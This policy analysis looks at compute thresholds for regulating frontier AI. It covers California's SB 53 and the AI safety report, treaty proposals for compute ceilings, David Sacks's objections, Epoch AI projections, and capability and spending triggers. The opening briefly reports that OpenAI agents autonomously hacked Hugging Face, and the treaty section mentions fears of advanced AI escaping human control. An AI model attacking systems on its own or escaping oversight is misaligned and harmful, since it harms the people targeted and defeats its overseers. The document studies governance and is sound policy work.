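On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The suit seeks to hold the company legally responsible for attacks by its agents.

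Two days later, in November, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency. Governor Newsom had ordered the report in a September executive order and appointed four outside experts to advise on it. The report is separate from the Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which has to address the 10^26 figure. The executive order had a wider purpose than that review.

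The main recommendations concern powers and duties. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to limit the use of AI to design its successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the report's recommendations would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither list includes a change to the compute threshold.

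The recommended baseline standards could still make the threshold less important, because the governor's announcement describes them as rules that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include a developer whose largest model took 10^24 operations to train. But legislators may prefer to limit the standards to companies above some size, and then they would again have to choose a measure.

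The report also proposes that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This figure would capture the work a model does in building other models, whereas SB 53 counts the operations that go into making a model.

Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them from January to carry out the recommendations, according to Hashim and colleagues.

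### Compute as a ceiling in treaty proposals

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control propose banning training runs above a compute threshold, rather than requiring tests or reports for them.

Proposed limits on training compute vary widely. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested capping training at about 10^27 operations and also capping the speed at which a system may run. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, proposed a training limit a thousand times lower. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10^24 operations. It would also ban more than 10^23 operations of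 further training on an existing model.

The limit on further training is needed because many models above 10^24 operations already exist, and some have public weights. Without it, a developer could download one of the public models and keep improving it with reinforcement learning, without ever starting a training run that exceeded the main limit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The draft treaty would therefore forbid repeating a training run from 2022, and the largest run it allowed would be about a twentieth of that size.

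Supporters of the ban think the stakes justify a rule far stricter than a reporting requirement. In the earlier formula for weighing errors, a ban makes F, the harm from a false positive, very large because society loses every useful model above the line. But if M, the harm from missing a dangerous model, is human extinction, even a small probability of it can justify the ban. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that a ban would not prevent it, will reject the ceiling even if they accept its supporters' claims about compute.

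Better algorithms cause more trouble for a ceiling than for a filter. A filter that has become too high still brings in the largest models, and the regulator can learn from those and adjust it. A ceiling that has become too high permits the very systems it was supposed to prevent. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a ceiling that starts at C₀ has to follow

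C(t) = C₀ / g^t

to keep the same capability out of reach after t years. How large g really is remains disputed, but suppose for illustration that it is 3. After two years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24, and the ceiling would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23. After four years, it would have to be about 1.2 × 10^22.

A lower ceiling is also harder to enforce. The draft treaty would require groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which is too slow to be attractive. Once the ceiling fell to 1.2 × 10^22, they could reach it in about three weeks, so the treaty would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, which many more people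 own.

The drafters propose to slow g itself. Their treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training methods, and would let a technical body revise the compute limits. The research ban makes the treaty far more intrusive than a limit on large data centres, because inspectors would have to monitor researchers' work as well as the use of chips. If the ban failed, the compute limits would have to keep falling.

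McCandlish's disclosure is already evidence against the highest of these ceilings, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that compute.

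## The case for a higher threshold or one that moves with the leading models

Critics of a low threshold worry that a law written for a handful of dangerous models will come to cover many harmless ones. Computing gets cheaper every year, so ordinary companies will later be able to afford a training run that only a few rich laboratories can pay for today. The Center for Data Innovation calls this wider coverage a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and warns that a regime meant for exceptional models becomes less targeted as more models fall under it.

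### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this argument against Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. On October 17, 2026, the day after the company's draft bill leaked, he wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced the post.

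Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for those models would therefore also apply to developers of much weaker ones, and well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms.

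Writing a safety framework or hiring an outside evaluator costs roughly the same whatever the size of the model, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and one of 10^27 costs about $700 million. If compliance costs $1 million per model, it adds about 14% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.14% to the cost of the larger.

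As chips get cheaper, compliance costs rise relative to training costs for developers near the threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, gives a median projection that computing power per dollar will grow by a factor of 1.3 a year. After five years at that rate, the $7 million run would cost under $2 million, and the same compliance work would add more than half to that cost.

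The burden would be much smaller under light duties, like those in the lower tier of California's SB 53, than under a law that requires regular outside evaluation.

### Whether leading models really use 10^27 operations

Sacks's figure seems to conflict with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Both could be true, since Anthropic may have trained a few much larger models, Sacks may have had other companies in mind, or the two may have counted different stages of training. But if his figure of 10^27 describes only the largest runs, a threshold near that level would miss some leading models.

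Public estimates can't establish whether any training run has passed 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's list of models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train had 33 entries in mid-2025. The largest estimate on it is 4.6 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 3. If the largest run had kept growing from there by a factor of 4.6 a year, in line with the historical trend, it would have passed 10^27 before the end of 2025. A run of that size is therefore plausible, but this extrapolation isn't evidence about any particular model.

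The list also shows how little outsiders know about individual models. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. It marks ten as speculative and gives no figure for eight of those. Its discussion of Claude Opus 4 suggests a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the American threshold. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that they exceed it.

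When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell 10^25 from 10^27, but often not enough to tell which side of 10^26 a model is on.

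The method also overestimates training compute when a developer has better algorithms, because its models score higher for the same compute. For that reason Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models either, because they do extra computation when answering. An outsider who judged the 2026 Claude models by their scores could easily overestimate their training compute by a wide margin.

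### Anthropic's limit to large developers

Anthropic had addressed the burden on small firms before Sacks raised it. Its June framework included a size test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic's summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the rules should apply only to companies that meet this test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

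Sacks was attacking the draft bill, however, which may differ from the policy framework behind it. Anthropic says the bill represents the framework's proposals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language and said it leaves out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Neither statement includes the bill's definition of a covered developer, but they make it likely that the bill requires a company to meet the size test as well as the compute test.

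If a compute threshold is paired with a revenue test, the complaint that it burdens small firms mostly fails, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue can pay for an evaluator. The complaint is stronger against the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which has no size test, although developers there can argue that a model over the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

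A company that earns $500 million from AI can easily afford a $7 million training run, so among companies of that size the compute threshold excludes hardly any that train general-purpose models. The law stays narrow almost entirely because of the $500 million test. But that figure is fixed too, and more companies will reach it as AI spreads through the software industry, which is why the word "eventually" in Sacks's post matters.

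Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, but the draft bill may be less flexible. Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, which leaves any strengthening to Congress. If the size limits are equally rigid, Congress would have to correct those as well.

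### How many models will cross each line

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection is the most detailed public estimate of how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Epoch AI first estimated how fast the largest training run would grow. Investment in the biggest computing cluster had been growing about threefold a year, and with cheaper hardware and slightly longer runs, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest run would grow about 4.6-fold a year.

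Epoch AI then estimated how much compute the other models would use relative to the largest one. Since 2010, a few models each year have come close to the largest run, and many more have used a small fraction of its compute. Epoch AI adjusted this pattern for the number of models it expected near the top, assumed that notable model releases would grow by 18% a year, and drew random samples to estimate how many models would pass each threshold.

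The median projection was a cumulative total of about 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off once the clusters now under construction are finished, and 528 in an aggressive one, where investment grows rapidly and more developers compete at the top. By 2030, 10^26 operations would be an average amount of compute for a notable model.

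Several of Epoch AI's choices lower these counts. It included only publicly known models that were notable, for example because they set a record or had many users. It also counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek-R1, which was built by further training DeepSeek's V3 model, does not add to the total. A regulator that treats later versions as separate models would have more models to oversee.

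But the projection could also be too high, because it assumes that developers keep putting their growing budgets into larger training runs. Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that a leading developer can make progress without doing so. Epoch AI did not model how training would change if developers shifted towards using more computing power when their models are in use. Such assumptions can change the forecast greatly, as shown by the very wide range of Erben and colleagues' forecasts for the European threshold.

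The number of companies affected is also smaller than the number of models, because one developer may release several covered models a year. The developer can write a single safety framework for all of them. Epoch AI left counting developers for future work, although that count would be more relevant to Sacks's concern.

Raising the fixed threshold would help only briefly. In the median projection, models pass 10^27 FLOP about a year after they pass 10^26, and more than 100 models have passed 10^27 by 2030.

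Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's current scope but argues that the legislature would have to keep updating the law's fixed threshold. Otherwise, the law would over time miss powerful new models that take less compute, while still covering inefficient older ones.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A relative threshold rises automatically. It covers any model whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest run to date:

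T = L / k

Here T is the threshold, L is the compute of the largest run so far, and k is the chosen factor. The AI Act already compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and a relative threshold would do the same for compute.

Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 operations in the first year, that this figure grows fivefold annually, and that the law sets k at 10. The table follows two models from the first year, one trained with 10^27 operations and the other with 3 × 10^26.

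| Year | Largest run | Threshold | Model at 10^27 | Model at 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| 1 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^28 | Not covered | Not covered |

A threshold that moves with the leading models keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. In Epoch AI's data, the median number of notable models released in a year with more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute was three. The median projection for 2030 is 11, but the aggressive scenario has 56, so this threshold could still cover many models if many developers stayed close to the leader.

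The drawback of a moving threshold is that models leave the law's scope without becoming any safer. In the example, the leading model of the first year drops out after about 17 months, when the largest run has grown tenfold. If its developer has already tested it and published the results, little may be lost except continuing duties such as reporting incidents. New models of the same size are a bigger problem. A start-up that trains a model with 10^27 operations in the third year has no duties, although a model trained with the same amount of compute was the law's main target two years earlier. With better algorithms, the start-up's model may well be more capable than the old one.

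Letting the threshold rise is acceptable if tests have found the models harmless or defences have improved, which are Heim and Koessler's grounds for raising a threshold. But if a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations proved able to help someone make a biological weapon, it would be perverse to let the threshold rise past that level. The law could cap the threshold at the compute used to train the smallest model that has failed a test. Once the threshold reached that cap, it would be fixed again, and the number of covered models would start to climb.

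A single large run can also move the threshold suddenly. Before Grok 3, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a one-tenth rule would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, moving GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, from well above the threshold to below it.

Even steady growth in the threshold can make it hard for developers to know their duties in advance. Epoch AI takes 100 days as a typical length for the largest training runs. A threshold that grows fivefold a year rises by about 55% in that time, so a model could be covered when training starts and exempt when it ends. The law could avoid this by using the threshold in force on the first day of training.

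The secrecy of the totals is harder to get around. The threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 if the regulator relied on the public estimate for Grok 3, and 10^26 if it accepted Sacks's figure. A developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 would be covered in the first case and exempt in the second. The regulator could collect the totals in confidence, but anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten to find the size of the largest run. Rounding the threshold would make that calculation less precise.

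A regulator would also have no compute totals from developers outside its jurisdiction, and would have to decide whether to count unreleased models. The company with the largest run would set the threshold for everyone. It could exempt all its own models below 5 × 10^26 operations from the law by doing a single run of 5 × 10^27.

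## The case for replacing compute with tests of capability or company size

Raising or lowering a compute threshold does not help with a model that gets its ability from better methods instead of more training. Two proposals would therefore replace compute as the main trigger for a law's duties. One would use what a model can do, and the other would use how much its developer spends on AI research.

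### Hooker's argument against compute

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published an early critique of the thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so any fixed threshold is likely to be set at the wrong level.

Fixed thresholds work well for things that change slowly. Doctors can use a set birth weight to decide which infants need extra care, because the distribution of birth weights will be much the same in ten years. Training compute is less suited to a fixed threshold because a few models use far more than the rest, and the distribution shifts every year. The capability developers get from a given amount of compute also changes as they find better data, better ways to improve a model after pre-training, and new architectures.

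Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22.5 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence against judging models by their size, but weaker evidence against judging them by training compute.

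Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. To justify a particular threshold, a regulator would need to know which abilities appear at which amount of compute. Researchers can predict a model's pre-training loss from its compute fairly well, but many practical abilities improve erratically, and the formulas used for prediction are often based on fewer than 100 models. Coding is an exception, with fairly predictable progress over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

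For example, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that amount, but according to Hooker, it and similar models did not seem to pose clearly different risks from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, regardless of what the model learned from them.

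Hooker recommends extra scrutiny for roughly the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. The index could still include compute, so this is not a pure capability test. Regulators could rank specialised models separately from general ones. The cutoff would be relative, like the European Union's threshold for risk of poverty, which is 60% of median income and so moves as wages grow.

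Such an index could rank a model with one dangerous capability below a mediocre model. If the index averages four scores out of 100, a model that scores 95 on biological weapons and 25 on the other three measures gets 42.5, while a model that scores 50 on everything gets 50. The effect of a percentage cutoff also depends on which models the regulator ranks. The top 5% of 200 models is ten models. If 1,000 minor variants joined the list, the top 5% would be 60, and the law would cover dozens of models that had not changed.

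Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, disputes two assumptions behind compute thresholds: that more compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk. Two similar language models pose different risks if one searches a historical archive and the other summarises hospital patients' notes. Cohere suggests focusing on the models that score highest on regularly updated benchmarks, and also considering where people use a model and how many people it affects. If the second assumption is as weak as the primer argues, a capability test alone would also misjudge risk.

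### Triggers based on what a model can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to apply stronger security and controls on release. These thresholds help a company that has already decided to test its models, but a law also has to determine who must run the tests.

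The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The agency would work with industry to write the definition and a process for updating it. An advantage of this approach is that models with the same abilities would have the same legal status, even if one developer used a huge training run and another distilled a stronger model. The proposal doesn't specify which tests to use or what score would qualify a model as frontier.

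*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, recommends choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. If the purpose is to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, test results fit better than compute. The report calls triggers based on test results promising but treats the question of which tests are trustworthy enough as open. It advises against using compute alone but accepts it as an initial filter that is easy to apply.

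The report also compares thresholds by when a developer can know the result, how easy the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 similarly requires the California Department of Technology, in its yearly review, to favour definitions that are known in advance, simple and verifiable by outsiders.

A capability test needs a trained model, so it can't be applied before training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous traits are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify.

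The test is not simple either, because its result depends on how hard the tester tries. A tester can give the model more time, better tools or more attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of its attempts, and the law covers any model that scores at least 50% on the test. If the tester counts a success whenever at least one of n independent attempts works, the expected score is

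1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

The model scores 5% with one attempt, 51% with 14 and 92% with 50. Whether the law covers it therefore depends on how many attempts the testing rules allow. The rules must also specify the tools and time allowed.

Outsiders can verify the results of capability tests more easily than they can verify training compute. The California report points out that an outsider can repeat a risk evaluation, while checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. However, the outsider needs access to the model and has to put in as much effort as the original testers did.

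Ball and Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. The public currently relies on the large developers to investigate these abilities, so such a law could leave everyone knowing less about them. A law could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to run tests, but that would burden thousands of small projects. If it required tests from only some developers, it would have to select those developers by another measure, such as compute or company size. This is why Heim and Koessler call the debate over which threshold is better "misguided" and treat capability thresholds as a supplement to compute.

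### Triggers based on the developer

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would use developers' spending to decide which ones to regulate. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that a legislature could count spending on compute alone. In 2025, they estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

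Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because developers keep changing their systems and have to defend them against new attacks. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each one separately. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Much of financial regulation therefore applies to the institution.

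Some risks also do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a foreign government build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. A company might also have one model that is very good at acting on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, and a rule that applied only to the stronger model would not cover this risk.

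A company trigger could also cover the leading Claude models that took less than 10^26 operations to train, but only if the legislature applied the duties to everything a large developer does. The compute used for each model would then not matter. SB 53 selects its large developers partly by revenue, but most of its duties still concern their frontier models.

Spending meets California's three aims fairly well. A company knows its budget before the year begins and has to check only one figure a year, not one for each model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, rates compute's share of research spending as highly feasible to measure. Companies already record research spending for budgets and taxes, and separating compute from labour is ordinary accounting. An auditor or tax authority could check those records without access to the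 model.

The difficult part is deciding which spending counts. A company with many other businesses might assign some engineers and data centres to general-purpose AI for part of the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work, which leaves room for argument. They expect some companies to try splitting their research among several legal entities. Banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together. There are so few companies at the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be fairly obvious.

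A much bigger gap is that a small firm with a very efficient method could escape the threshold. Suppose building a leading model normally takes $2 billion of research spending a year, and a new method cuts this to a third. A laboratory using the method would spend about $670 million and fall below a $1 billion threshold, although its model was as capable as the others. The California report warns against general measures of company size because they can miss small developers with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and can include huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI research spending would exclude those huge companies but could still miss the small developers.

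Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty, and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

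California has yet to settle whom its law should cover in the long run. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Since SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about risk, that expertise is a reason to cover the large companies as a whole, although a small laboratory with a new method may have evidence that none of them has.

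Some people in this debate have since joined companies that any of these triggers would probably cover. Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, is at Anthropic.

### Systems that keep learning after release

A capability test measures a system as it is on the day of the test. If the system keeps learning, it may later pass a threshold it did not reach at release, so someone has to decide whether to retest it on a schedule or after some defined change. If each customer's copy learns separately, testing one copy reveals little about the others. Still, a new test can detect a gain in ability whatever its source, which neither the original training-compute total nor the developer's budget can do.

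When a law's coverage depends on the company, changing a system does not affect whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, but do not endorse, a possible duty for covered developers to disclose at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, developers would disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm. These disclosures would not require anyone to decide when an updated system had become a new model.

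The developer would still need capability tests to find anything worth disclosing, but it could not escape the law by failing to run them. The duty would also not cover some learning, such as when a customer downloads a model and keeps training it privately. The original developer is no longer storing or deploying that copy and may know nothing about it.

Continual learning also complicates the spending figure. A company might spend $700 million on research and $600 million on running a system that learns from its users. It would exceed a $1 billion threshold only if the $600 million counted as research rather than as an operating cost. Accountants could split the $600 million, but they would need a rule for how much of the computing served customers and how much improved the system.

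### Mixed designs

Most laws combine several measures, and their reach depends on whether a developer must meet all the conditions or only one. California requires both high compute and high revenue for its heavier duties. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, an amendment added a revenue condition of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 (California Assembly, 2025). Each added condition narrows the law, so the revenue floor protects small firms but cannot extend the law to a capable model trained with little compute.

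The EU AI Act can cover such a model, because the Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission may consider, including the size of the model and its training data, the estimated cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that distilling a large model into a smaller one may therefore be an unreliable way to avoid the Act.

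The table compares how different triggers treat two difficult cases.

| Trigger | Large company, capable model below the compute threshold | Small company, model above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Model not covered | Lighter duties |
| EU: compute, or designation by the Commission | Covered if designated | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
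| Spending over $1 billion a year | Covered | Not covered |
| One model above 10^26 brings in the whole company | Covered if the company has another model above 10^26 | Covered |

The last row is a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a sensible intermediate step. It uses compute to select the developer, then applies duties to all of that developer's risky activities. Because it would cover only companies that train at least one very large model, it would not reach a company that gets to the frontier without training one.

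Under the EU's approach, developers below 10^25 cannot know in advance whether the Commission will designate their model. The approach also depends on the Commission or its panel noticing the model, perhaps after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests making the exceptions more predictable by using several triggers, any of which would be enough for a model to qualify. One would cover general capability and the others particular risks. A specialised model that was dangerous only in biology could then qualify without a high average score.

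California's Department of Technology could recommend a spending test for "large frontier developers", which SB 53 describes as well-resourced. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales fits that description, but a revenue test would not cover it. But to cover a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations, the legislature would also have to change the basic definition of a frontier developer.

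## How well training compute predicts capability across architectures

Compute thresholds rely on training compute to predict capability. It does so well within one developer's series of similar models, but much less well across developers. Among models from the same period, compute explains roughly a third to just under a half of the differences in benchmark scores, and models with equal scores can differ more than tenfold in training compute. New architectures make compute a still weaker predictor because they change how much capability a model gains from each training operation.

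### The scaling law

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its training compute rises. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual form:

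L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, because text is not fully predictable. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments.

Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and the loss will differ. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which used similar compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Compute therefore predicts loss well only when developers choose a good ratio of tokens to parameters, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at about 20 to 1.

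For well-balanced models, the law reduces to compute alone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained standard language models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations and fitted this curve:

L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618)

The loss falls from 2.74 at 10^19 operations to 2.38 at 10^20, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 13%. Over that range, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 6% to about 9%. The curve has no floor E, so it cannot hold indefinitely, and it does not reliably predict the loss of a model trained with around 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

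### From loss to performance on a task

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, while success at a task may depend on a few of them. Forecasters often link the two with an S-shaped curve. A simple version is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (L₀ − L)))

where L₀ is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right. The table applies this to two invented tasks, extending the curve from Wang and colleagues past the range they fitted.

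| Training compute | Loss | Easier task (L₀ = 2.0) | Harder task (L₀ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.74 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10^20 | 2.38 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 10^21 | 2.06 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 10^22 | 1.79 | 89% | 5% |

The loss falls steadily, but accuracy on the easier task stays near zero and then rises sharply, while accuracy on the harder task has barely begun to improve. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a regulator would need to know its L₀, which is hard to estimate before some model begins to succeed.

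Performance on real tasks is less predictable than this, as Hooker pointed out. As models grow, some scores improve, others level off and some get worse, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concluded that there is usually no predictable relationship, even when the training and test data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing this research, cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

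Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and used the runs below 6 × 10^21 operations to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was two percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on maths word problems. They got this precision by keeping the architecture, data mix and ratio of tokens to parameters the same across runs. A regulator cannot do that when comparing different companies' models, although a developer can when forecasting its own next model.

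### How much compute explains among released models

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Compute played no part in the calculation, so setting the results against compute is a fair test. Capability turned out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

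capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects how good the training methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three of Meta's Llama series, each with four models. They got 0.18 for the first series, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. At the average of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the Llama 3.1 value it adds 0.28, so k is uncertain even within one company's models.

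A single number summarises a model's general ability fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, with a low of 0.46. These correlations are partly due to the index being calculated from the same benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

The index is least informative about how compute relates to capability in the newest models. It sets GPT-5 at 150, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed GPT-6 Astra in the lead at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 has a public training-compute total to compare with its score. In a discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI acknowledged that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

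Families of models also differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, which is a problem for compute thresholds because they don't adjust for these differences. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that, after adjusting for these differences, the same few underlying abilities predict performance on many tasks.

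Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much this matters. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

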